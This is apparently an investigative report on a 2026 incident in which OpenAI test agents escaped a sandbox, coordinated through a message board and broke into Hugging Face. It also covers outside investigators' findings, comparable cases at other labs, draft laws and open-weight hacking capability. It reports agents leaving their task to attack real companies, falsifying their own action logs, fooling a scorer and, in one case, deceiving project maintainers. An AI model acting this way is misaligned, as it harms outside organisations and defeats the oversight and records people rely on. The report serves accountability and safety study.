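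This is stronger evidence than the claim about July, because the system caught something in real use. OpenAI also responded more strongly than in June, when it let a test continue after finding agents using the repository as a stepping stone. In September it stopped its most important research for about 11 days. The containment measures worked less well. OpenAI had said in August that no single compromise should give a model unauthorised access to the internet, but a configuration error did so. EconoTimes does not report how long the model was online before the monitors noticed.

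On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a leading model. Its early guidelines include investigating incidents of misalignment. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

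By November, OpenAI had also built the shutdown tool it promised in August. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every use of a model in the company's research infrastructure and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. The central record should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a running model, as it did until 29 July.

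The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop the model. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns, and on 27 June staff decided against stopping at all. A faster switch would have made little difference in either case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a more important change. EconoTimes reports that if one of OpenAI's leading research models reaches the internet, the system now alerts staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff therefore no longer have to decide whether to stop the model in the situation that led to the July attack.

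Almost all the evidence that these measures work comes from OpenAI. A court may examine some of it, because California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, according to a notice in EconoTimes on the same day. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. Any escapes after August would count against the new measures, and a long series of earlier ones would make it harder for OpenAI to describe the July incident as an outlier.

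## How far outsiders could check OpenAI's account

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the July incident while its own investigation was still running. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They could check much of what OpenAI has said about its agents but very little of what it has said about its own decisions.

### The terms of the investigation

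The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators would look at which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

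OpenAI limited the period the investigators could examine to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw date from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the first message board in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how effective OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were. On-call staff advised on 27 June, within the agreed dates, that a test need not stop, but none of the seven questions covered that advice.

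The investigators also could not run the internal research model. They could read what its agents had written in July but could not test whether one of those agents, given a solvable task, would still join the attack.

### Checking that the records were complete

The investigators did not want to rely on records that OpenAI had picked for them. They began their first visit with about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message board entries. OpenAI later added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

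On their second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators identified the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for traces of the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

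The investigators then drew another 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more, but could not identify the author of the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts record only a little over 90% of that activity, because many have gaps or stop early.

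*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg a third, only partially trained model had taken part. All the transcripts came from the internal research model or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one message in 100 has no known author, agents outside the collection probably wrote no more than about 5% of the messages. A third model could have attacked without posting, but it could not have written a large share of the board's messages. Bloomberg's source may have meant the model involved in the separate episode of 19 July.

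The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. The typical error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and errors are likely to be larger where an agent rarely saw the time. These errors should not change the finding on motive, because it depends on a gap of about a day between the agents' method for producing answers and their discovery of working credentials.

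The board's contents are harder to verify. Before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had twice gained administrator rights over the repository that held it, on 13 and 19 July. The investigators found no successful deletions and thought tampering unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

### Falsified records and an AI reader

Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, so they do little to undermine the main findings. But the investigators could not rule out a more skilful forgery that they had missed. They found no sign that agents had altered their recorded reasoning.

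A log that an agent can tamper with is therefore weak evidence of what the agent did. Investigators need a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as one held by another company. They also need time. The three learned of the falsified records only on their third visit, and an earlier search for deception had missed these records. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, its report would not have mentioned the falsified records.

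Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read them and spot-checked its work where they could. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. In one case METR describes, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review the case, it suggested that Sol's write-up may have been too harsh.

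The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Sol was known to be too lenient. A lenient reader is unlikely to invent evidence that agents knew they were breaking the rules, but it could easily overlook attempts to deceive people, so the finding that such attempts were rare is less reliable. A model from another developer could reread a sample of the transcripts to test that finding.

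### The dispute over independence

Critics of the arrangement say the team was too small, the scope too narrow and OpenAI's control too great for the result to count as independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and could decline to invite the investigators next time. Some critics want investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with full control over what they publish.

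OpenAI used its right to redact. It allowed 30 direct extracts from the agents' chains of thought, while the investigators' private version contained more than 100. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. METR states that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew a report could discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

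The investigators think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, answered their questions during a busy period, and twice let them return when the data was inadequate.

The investigators have a better case than the critics on the seven agreed questions. They contradicted OpenAI's public explanation of the agents' motive, reported the falsified records and described the weaknesses of their own evidence in detail. A company with full control over the report would probably have prevented at least some of this. But the critics are right about the scope, because the excluded subjects include most of the decisions OpenAI might be to blame for.

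OpenAI also published its own report on the same day. METR and Redwood had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit, though the timing could give the impression that they had endorsed it.

### Which claims have outside support

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own systems and described it publicly before anyone had told it who was responsible. METR and Redwood, by contrast, independently analysed records that OpenAI had supplied. They relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for technical details of the break-in.

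The evidence is strongest where these sources agree. OpenAI dates the last significant attack on Hugging Face to 13 July, Hugging Face says it cut off access that day, and the transcripts show agents finding that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

| Claim | Support beyond OpenAI's word |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs, METR's reading of transcripts |
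| Agents that should have worked alone attacked together | METR, using OpenAI's records |
| Two models carried out the attack | METR, which cannot rule out a small role for others |
| Agents gained control of the package repository in June | One transcript that METR read |
| Staff misjudged warnings in May, June and July | None |
| Training had rewarded rule-breaking | None |
| The breach of 19 July did not affect customer data | None |
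| The new monitoring would have caught the attack | None |

OpenAI had little reason to invent its unsupported claims about missed warnings and faulty training, since they reflect badly on it, but it may have left out worse details. Its unsupported claims about customer data and monitoring need outside confirmation more, because they reassure its customers.

Hugging Face also has an interest in reassuring people, and its finding that nobody had tampered with its public models rests mainly on its own checks. CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI could provide another check, but outsiders can assess it only if CrowdStrike publishes what it found.

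### What could compel a fuller inquiry

METR had asked for much more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of cases where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. It also wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious cases, or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in May.

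Under this proposal, investigators could run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search training data for earlier examples. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared, which could settle whether OpenAI's faulty rewards contributed to the attack. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The proposal would still allow a company to refuse one.

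Several bills in Congress would require some disclosure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It would give large AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident. It would also require them to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after such an incident.

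The bill might not cover the July attack. It covers loss of control and the concealment of a model's actions from monitoring, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI never offered the internal research model to others.

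The testing exemption in the *AI Kill Switch Act* might not cover the whole episode. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers had clearly left one. The agents also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could claim that exemption for everything that happened. The bill's sponsors probably did not have this case in mind, since the published draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face revealed the intrusion. They could close the gap by ending the exemption once a model reaches a system outside the test.

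Even without the exemption, the reporting deadline would have changed little in July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The bill's investigative powers would be more useful, because the department could demand documents and sworn testimony, and a company under a shutdown order would have to preserve the model and its activity records. But freedom of information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit, so the public might learn nothing new.

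Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another House bill, is better suited to this kind of incident. It would require developers to report behaviour such as evading oversight or seeking unauthorised access to the Commerce Department within seven days. Behaviour would be exempt only if a test designed to provoke it was the sole cause, the model was not in commercial use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in such use. OpenAI designed its test to measure attacks on assigned programs, so the exemption would be hard to apply to a break-in at another company.

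The shorter deadline could also have prompted an earlier report. OpenAI's responders found on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages and reaching other parts of its network. If the law had covered that discovery, a report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face. But the responders thought the test could continue, and people who misjudge an incident may not report it. The bill would also require reports of near misses that only luck or an outsider's actions kept from causing serious harm.

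In return, Moran's bill would bar courts from admitting the reports as evidence against the developer. Governments could not use them to regulate or penalise it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. These limits might make companies more candid, but anyone seeking to hold a company responsible would have to obtain the same facts independently.

A third bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also before the House, lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident. Its exemption for tests applies to another listed incident, deception of the developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, concludes that any escape from a test sandbox would count. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, which would also require security audits by government-accredited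 auditors. Regular audits could examine the safeguards and training that METR's agreement excluded, if the auditors had enough access.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, because otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, outlined changes to that bill on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules, but had not yet published the new text.

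Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses without waiting for any of these bills, and California may obtain internal records through its lawsuit against OpenAI. Either could ask why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

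## What the incident shows about autonomous hacking

The main facts of the July break-in are well enough established to test Hanslovan's interpretation of them. He was one of several people to say that autonomous hacking was no longer theoretical. Hugging Face said so on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI cited government tests of long attacks and wrote that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Three days later, Alspach (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are ‘No Longer Theoretical’*, quoted Harpreet Sidhu, head of cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying that autonomous threat activity "is now real".

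Their agreement adds little to the evidence because they were all reacting to the same event, and most of them sell something that the event makes more attractive. Another executive in Alspach's article, Chris Cagnazzi of the technology firm Presidio, said that such events create "a tremendous amount of opportunity" and push clients to act.

"Real" could mean three things: that AI models can break into a defended, working system without a person directing them, that they will do so unasked, or that criminals can make them do so at will. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a criminal could order an obedient model to attack, and a model that attacks unasked is of no use to criminals if only its developer can run it. The July incident proves that models can break in without direction. It is more limited evidence that they will do so unasked, and only indirect evidence that criminals can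 make them do so.

### Breaking in without direction

Before July, much of the evidence on what models could do alone came from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used two. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

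In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they show that both could complete a long attack.

The results also depend on how many tokens an agent is allowed to use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The very large budgets that OpenAI gave some of its agents in July therefore probably mattered a good deal.

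These exercises leave out much of what protects a real network. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and the model starts with access to the network. In the July incident, by contrast, OpenAI's agents had to find their own way into Hugging Face, which had automated detection. The agents gained administrator access to several clusters before Hugging Face's team eventually removed them.

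OpenAI went further in its August report and said that the agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". "Hardened" overstates Hugging Face's security, since the agents got furthest by using a shared account with far too many rights, and the company took 46 hours to remove them from its servers. The incident shows that models can break into a capable technology company that has made some ordinary mistakes, but not that they could break into an organisation with few such mistakes or stay hidden for long.

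Ordinary mistakes are common, though, and models are good at combining them. In a separate project on a real cloud system, AISI found that one leading model could work out a five-step route from an ordinary user's account to other users' data. This cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Hanslovan said that the event had "crossed the threshold", and Hugging Face's Delangue called it "possibly the first of its kind". Later disclosures make both descriptions doubtful. Anthropic has since found that one of its models broke into real systems in January 2026, and Google's models did so in May, both before the public learned of such attacks in July. In August, OpenAI made the narrower claim that this was the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Even that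 became less certain in September, when outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, in May.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

OpenAI had told each of its agents to hack only one program inside a sandbox, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports the sceptical view of the firm's analysts that the break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic would not have happened without prompting, and that it is unclear whether models are really escaping on their own. The analysts are right that all of these agents were prompted to hack, but OpenAI's instructions did not extend to attacking another company.

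The cases at other developers help show how much of the incident depended on OpenAI's particular models and test. Those cases had different causes, so they are evidence for different things.

Anthropic has reported four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out to reach the internet. According to Anthropic, the models in the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws.

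In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Over four separate runs, it collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. The remaining July disclosure describes an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying it as real.

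Anthropic found the fourth and earliest incident in August, in records its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had reasonably believed that everything was simulated. It partly withdrew that defence in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. Anthropic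 concluded that the model had interpreted the signs in whatever way let it carry on.

The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first looked. In most of Anthropic's reruns, that model continued the attack.

Other developers soon reported similar cases. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's system. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a spokesperson who blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

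Google's three cases became public only in September, although the company had known about them since July. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the newspaper report that prompted Google to confirm them. During a test run by Irregular in May, Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company's system and used credentials from a public repository to get into two others. Google said it had seen no need to tell the public because the model ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real.

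In a similar case, an Irregular test had the same sort of configuration mistake, and an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI disclosed the case in early August, so it is probably among the "additional compromises involving OpenAI models" that CRN mentioned alongside Hanslovan's interview.

AISI's own incident had a different cause, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In late July, AISI made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, using several models. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It invented a second person to vouch for the code and sent the project's maintainers deceptive emails. None of the attempts succeeded, as far as AISI knows. But this agent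 set out to deceive people, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely did.

| Case | How the agents reached the internet | What they did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Broke out through an unknown flaw | Most carried on, knowing it was out of bounds |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Configuration mistake | Carried on, assuming it was part of the exercise |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Configuration mistake | Explained the signs away and carried on |
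| Anthropic, research model | Configuration mistake | Stopped, after a long attack |
| Google, Gemini | Test run by Irregular | Stopped |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Configuration mistake | Not yet published |
| OpenAI, real website | Configuration mistake | Mistook it for part of the exercise |
| AISI, several models | Deliberate access | Unclear whether they recognised it |

Only the Hugging Face agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, so that case is the best evidence of what models can do. It is also the clearest case of agents knowingly leaving their task. The configuration cases are better evidence of how little an autonomous compromise can require. Each of Anthropic's runs involved a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours, with no message board and no other agents to encourage it.

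Irregular took part in tests for four developers, so the containment failures they disclosed were not independent, and Irregular's mistakes may account for most of them. The disclosures are more independent as evidence about the models, since systems from four different companies all broke into real organisations when a hacking exercise made it possible.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or 8%. The rates differ so much partly because Anthropic's total included every run in which Claude could conceivably have reached the internet, and in most of these it probably had no working connection or no reason to use one. AISI's total covered attempts at two challenges in which every agent was online. AISI's figure is closer to the risk when an unrestricted model has a hacking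 task and an open connection, though another challenge might give a very different result.

Newer models seem to behave better, though still not well. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits and measured how often models took a severely harmful action outside them. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 went out of bounds in such tests about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic doesn't know whether they would do the same to a real company.

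All of these were hacking exercises. A model that attacks strangers while doing office work would be a much wider problem, but the evidence for it is weaker. In May, OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to get round their restrictions while filling in a spreadsheet. Willison lists several later discoveries. Agents on a web research task spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI agents had edited its pages and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. An OpenAI executive has also referred to a "Medicare breach", after which the company added monitoring to stop training when a model goes online without permission.

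Misusing a wiki is much less serious than taking over a company's servers, but the agents that did it had not been told to hack anything. Their behaviour suggests that a hacking task makes an attack more likely and more damaging, but that agents sometimes use other people's systems without one. So far, the well-documented break-ins have come from hacking tests with safeguards off. They show that models will sometimes attack real organisations unasked, but not that customers' agents are likely to do so in ordinary work.

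### The objection that the safeguards were off

OpenAI's test differed from ordinary use in at least five ways. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters, set a task that called for hacking, allowed some agents very large budgets, run thousands of agents in parallel, and used a model that nobody outside the company could get. Someone who buys access to GPT-5.6 Sol can ask for a hack but has none of the other advantages, and the filters are meant to block such requests. On this view, people can learn a lot from the July incident about how AI companies should run tests, but little about the threats facing everyone else. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos made a version of this argument at the end of July in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calling the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and arguing that long-established security basics still decide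 the outcome.

McKerchar is right about the cause. A better sandbox at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, and no criminal was involved. But the objection assumes that attackers must use models with working safeguards, when they can use an open-weight model instead. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute calls removing such a model's safeguards "trivial".

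Tests of recent open-weight models suggest that their safeguards may do little to stop an attacker. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that this model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

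Safeguards on commercial models can also fail. In June, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber restrictions (Fortune, 2026).

The other conditions are also less of an obstacle to a criminal than they first appear:

| Condition in July | Could a criminal match it? |
|---|---|
| Cyber filters off | Yes, with an open-weight model |
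| A task that called for hacking | Yes, by giving the order |
| Large budgets | Yes, at a cost |
| Thousands of agents at once | Yes, at a higher cost |
| A model as capable as those in July | Probably not yet with a downloadable model |

Agents ordered to attack would also not need to misbehave. OpenAI's agents had to drift from their task before they attacked Hugging Face, and they spent much of their effort fooling a scorer. A criminal's agents could work on the target from the start. Whether models attack unasked therefore has almost no bearing on whether criminals can use them, and better-behaved commercial models would not eliminate that risk.

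The cost of running hacking agents depends heavily on the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the GLM-5.2 price, 700 such runs, one for each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face, would cost about $32,000, and launching 20,000 agents would cost about $920,000. OpenAI has not said how many tokens its agents used, so the real figures could be much higher or lower. Still, many criminal groups can afford $32,000, and a few might be able to afford $920,000.

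An attacker might not have to pay for all the agents. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who pointed out that OpenAI's agents changed their behaviour because of notes left by other agents. If personal AI agents respond the same way to messages in email or shared documents, an attacker could try to hijack other people's agents and have each one pass the instructions on. Nobody set out to do this in July, but the way the agents responded to the notes makes such an attack easier to imagine.

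### What an attacker can download

The reply to the safeguards objection depends mostly on the remaining factor, the model. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the incident gave "a peek" at how a typical attacker's abilities would develop in the coming months, and that open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones. He also urged readers to adopt OpenAI's security products, but independent measurements broadly support his estimate of the gap.

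AISI measured the gap by finding which earlier closed model each open-weight model most resembled. It gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, that tested skills such as finding flaws and breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI had not tried to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

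The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is similar. On 16 October 2026, this collection of the research group's findings put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. Epoch AI and AISI measure the gap differently, so this does not show that it has widened since July. If the gap stays the same, downloadable models should match the hacking ability of July's best closed models in January or February 2027.

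Open-weight models can be only months behind closed models and still be far less capable if the closed models have just improved sharply. In AISI's July results, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to about step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Mythos Preview, a couple of months older than GLM-5.2, had finished the whole range in most of its attempts. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

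A criminal using GLM-5.2 in July therefore probably could not have repeated the whole attack on Hugging Face, even with thousands of agents. More tokens would have helped, but the model stalled in AISI's tests even with 100 million tokens per attempt. Experts told Axios that open-weight models would match the July attack within months. That forecast depends on open-weight developers repeating April's jump about as quickly as they have caught up before.

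Most organisations are easier to break into than Hugging Face, though, so Anthropic's cases are more informative for them than OpenAI's. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems on its own. GLM-5.2, which anyone has been able to download since June, has about the same hacking ability as the finished Opus 4.6 on both AISI's short tasks and CAISI's tests. If those tests are a fair guide, then for about half a year people without access to a leading laboratory have had a model that can carry out some break-ins autonomously.

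That comparison has weak points. GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's long exercise than on its short tasks, and a real break-in is more like the long exercise. Anthropic has also not yet studied the January incident in depth, so it is unclear how hard the targets were. Running GLM-5.2 in a copy of that exercise, against simulated versions of the real targets, would be a better test than comparing benchmark scores.

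Other evidence suggests that open-weight models can already do some skilled work that attackers value. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. This is close to the skill that ExploitGym measures. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, because the fix shows where to look, but every user who has not yet received the fix is exposed.

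The intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had expressed a similar view in June, the month before the incident, warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), writing in a security newsletter, took the warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep these capabilities from people who would misuse them. Uren agreed with that assessment because open-weight models had advanced so far.

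Criminals may have little reason to copy July's attack. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios that hackers would probably spend the following months using AI agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, rather than trying new techniques. To do that, an attacker can choose easy targets, approve the important steps personally and use a weaker model than the one OpenAI's agents ran on.

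## Attacks by people using AI agents

In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). ChannelLife reported that a person chose the targets and then handed control to the AI. Most attackers that year mainly used AI to produce familiar attacks faster, according to Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025*.

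### The ConnectWise attack

In October 2026, attackers reached businesses through ConnectWise, which makes software that managed IT service providers use to run their customers' systems. This makes the attack the most useful case for testing Hanslovan's warning. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup product copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, where each customer has a separate area called a tenant. Cloud Backup needs permission to read and restore most of what a tenant contains, and it has that permission in every tenant where a customer has approved it.

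Attackers stole the credential that Cloud Backup uses to sign in, and on 15 October they tried it on one tenant after another. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), ConnectWise held the credential, and nothing a customer did could have exposed it.

Six days later, Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The group had used ARTEX, a free framework for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX coordinates a team of AI agents and works with any AI model. Kapko reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) that, according to Microsoft, ARTEX can run a test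 from the first survey of a target to the theft of data "with little needed human interaction".

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Microsoft says the group tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants but not how many it got into. Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October. According to *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), about a week later Huntress had seen attempts on more than 1,000 tenants, of which more than 300 appeared to succeed. Jonathan Semon, a Huntress analyst, cautioned that some of these tenants did not have the ConnectWise application, so a successful sign-in did not always give the attackers access. Microsoft added that a sign-in does not prove anyone took data.

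In some tenants, the attackers also set up other ways back in that could keep working after ConnectWise cut off the stolen credential. Dustin Bolander, who runs a managed service provider in Texas, told Burke that some businesses still didn't know they had intruders and that no one would ever know the full number.

Stopping the attack also meant that businesses the attackers had never reached lost their backup service. On 17 October, ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup and two other services, cutting off thousands of managed service providers. It ran help sessions every two hours, day and night, to show them how to look for intruders. Cloud Backup was fully restored on 28 October, according to *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026).

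Seven months earlier, ConnectWise's security chief, Patrick Beggs, had described this kind of risk in the foreword to the company's *2026 MSP Threat Report* (2026). He wrote that when trust fails anywhere among providers and their suppliers, the consequences "extend quickly across clients, vendors, and shared infrastructure".

The attack supports Hanslovan's claim that "we've all been drafted", because a business could be affected without using AI or having heard of ConnectWise. But that exposure came from the supplier's credential, and anyone who stole it could have entered the same tenants with ordinary software.

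### How fast the attackers moved

Most coverage of the attack quotes a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, a figure Kapko gives for two different events. In the four days to 14 October, Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times, at up to 2,900 failures per minute, and the campaign did not succeed. Microsoft also says the group reached the 2,250 ConnectWise tenants at 2,900 attempts per minute.

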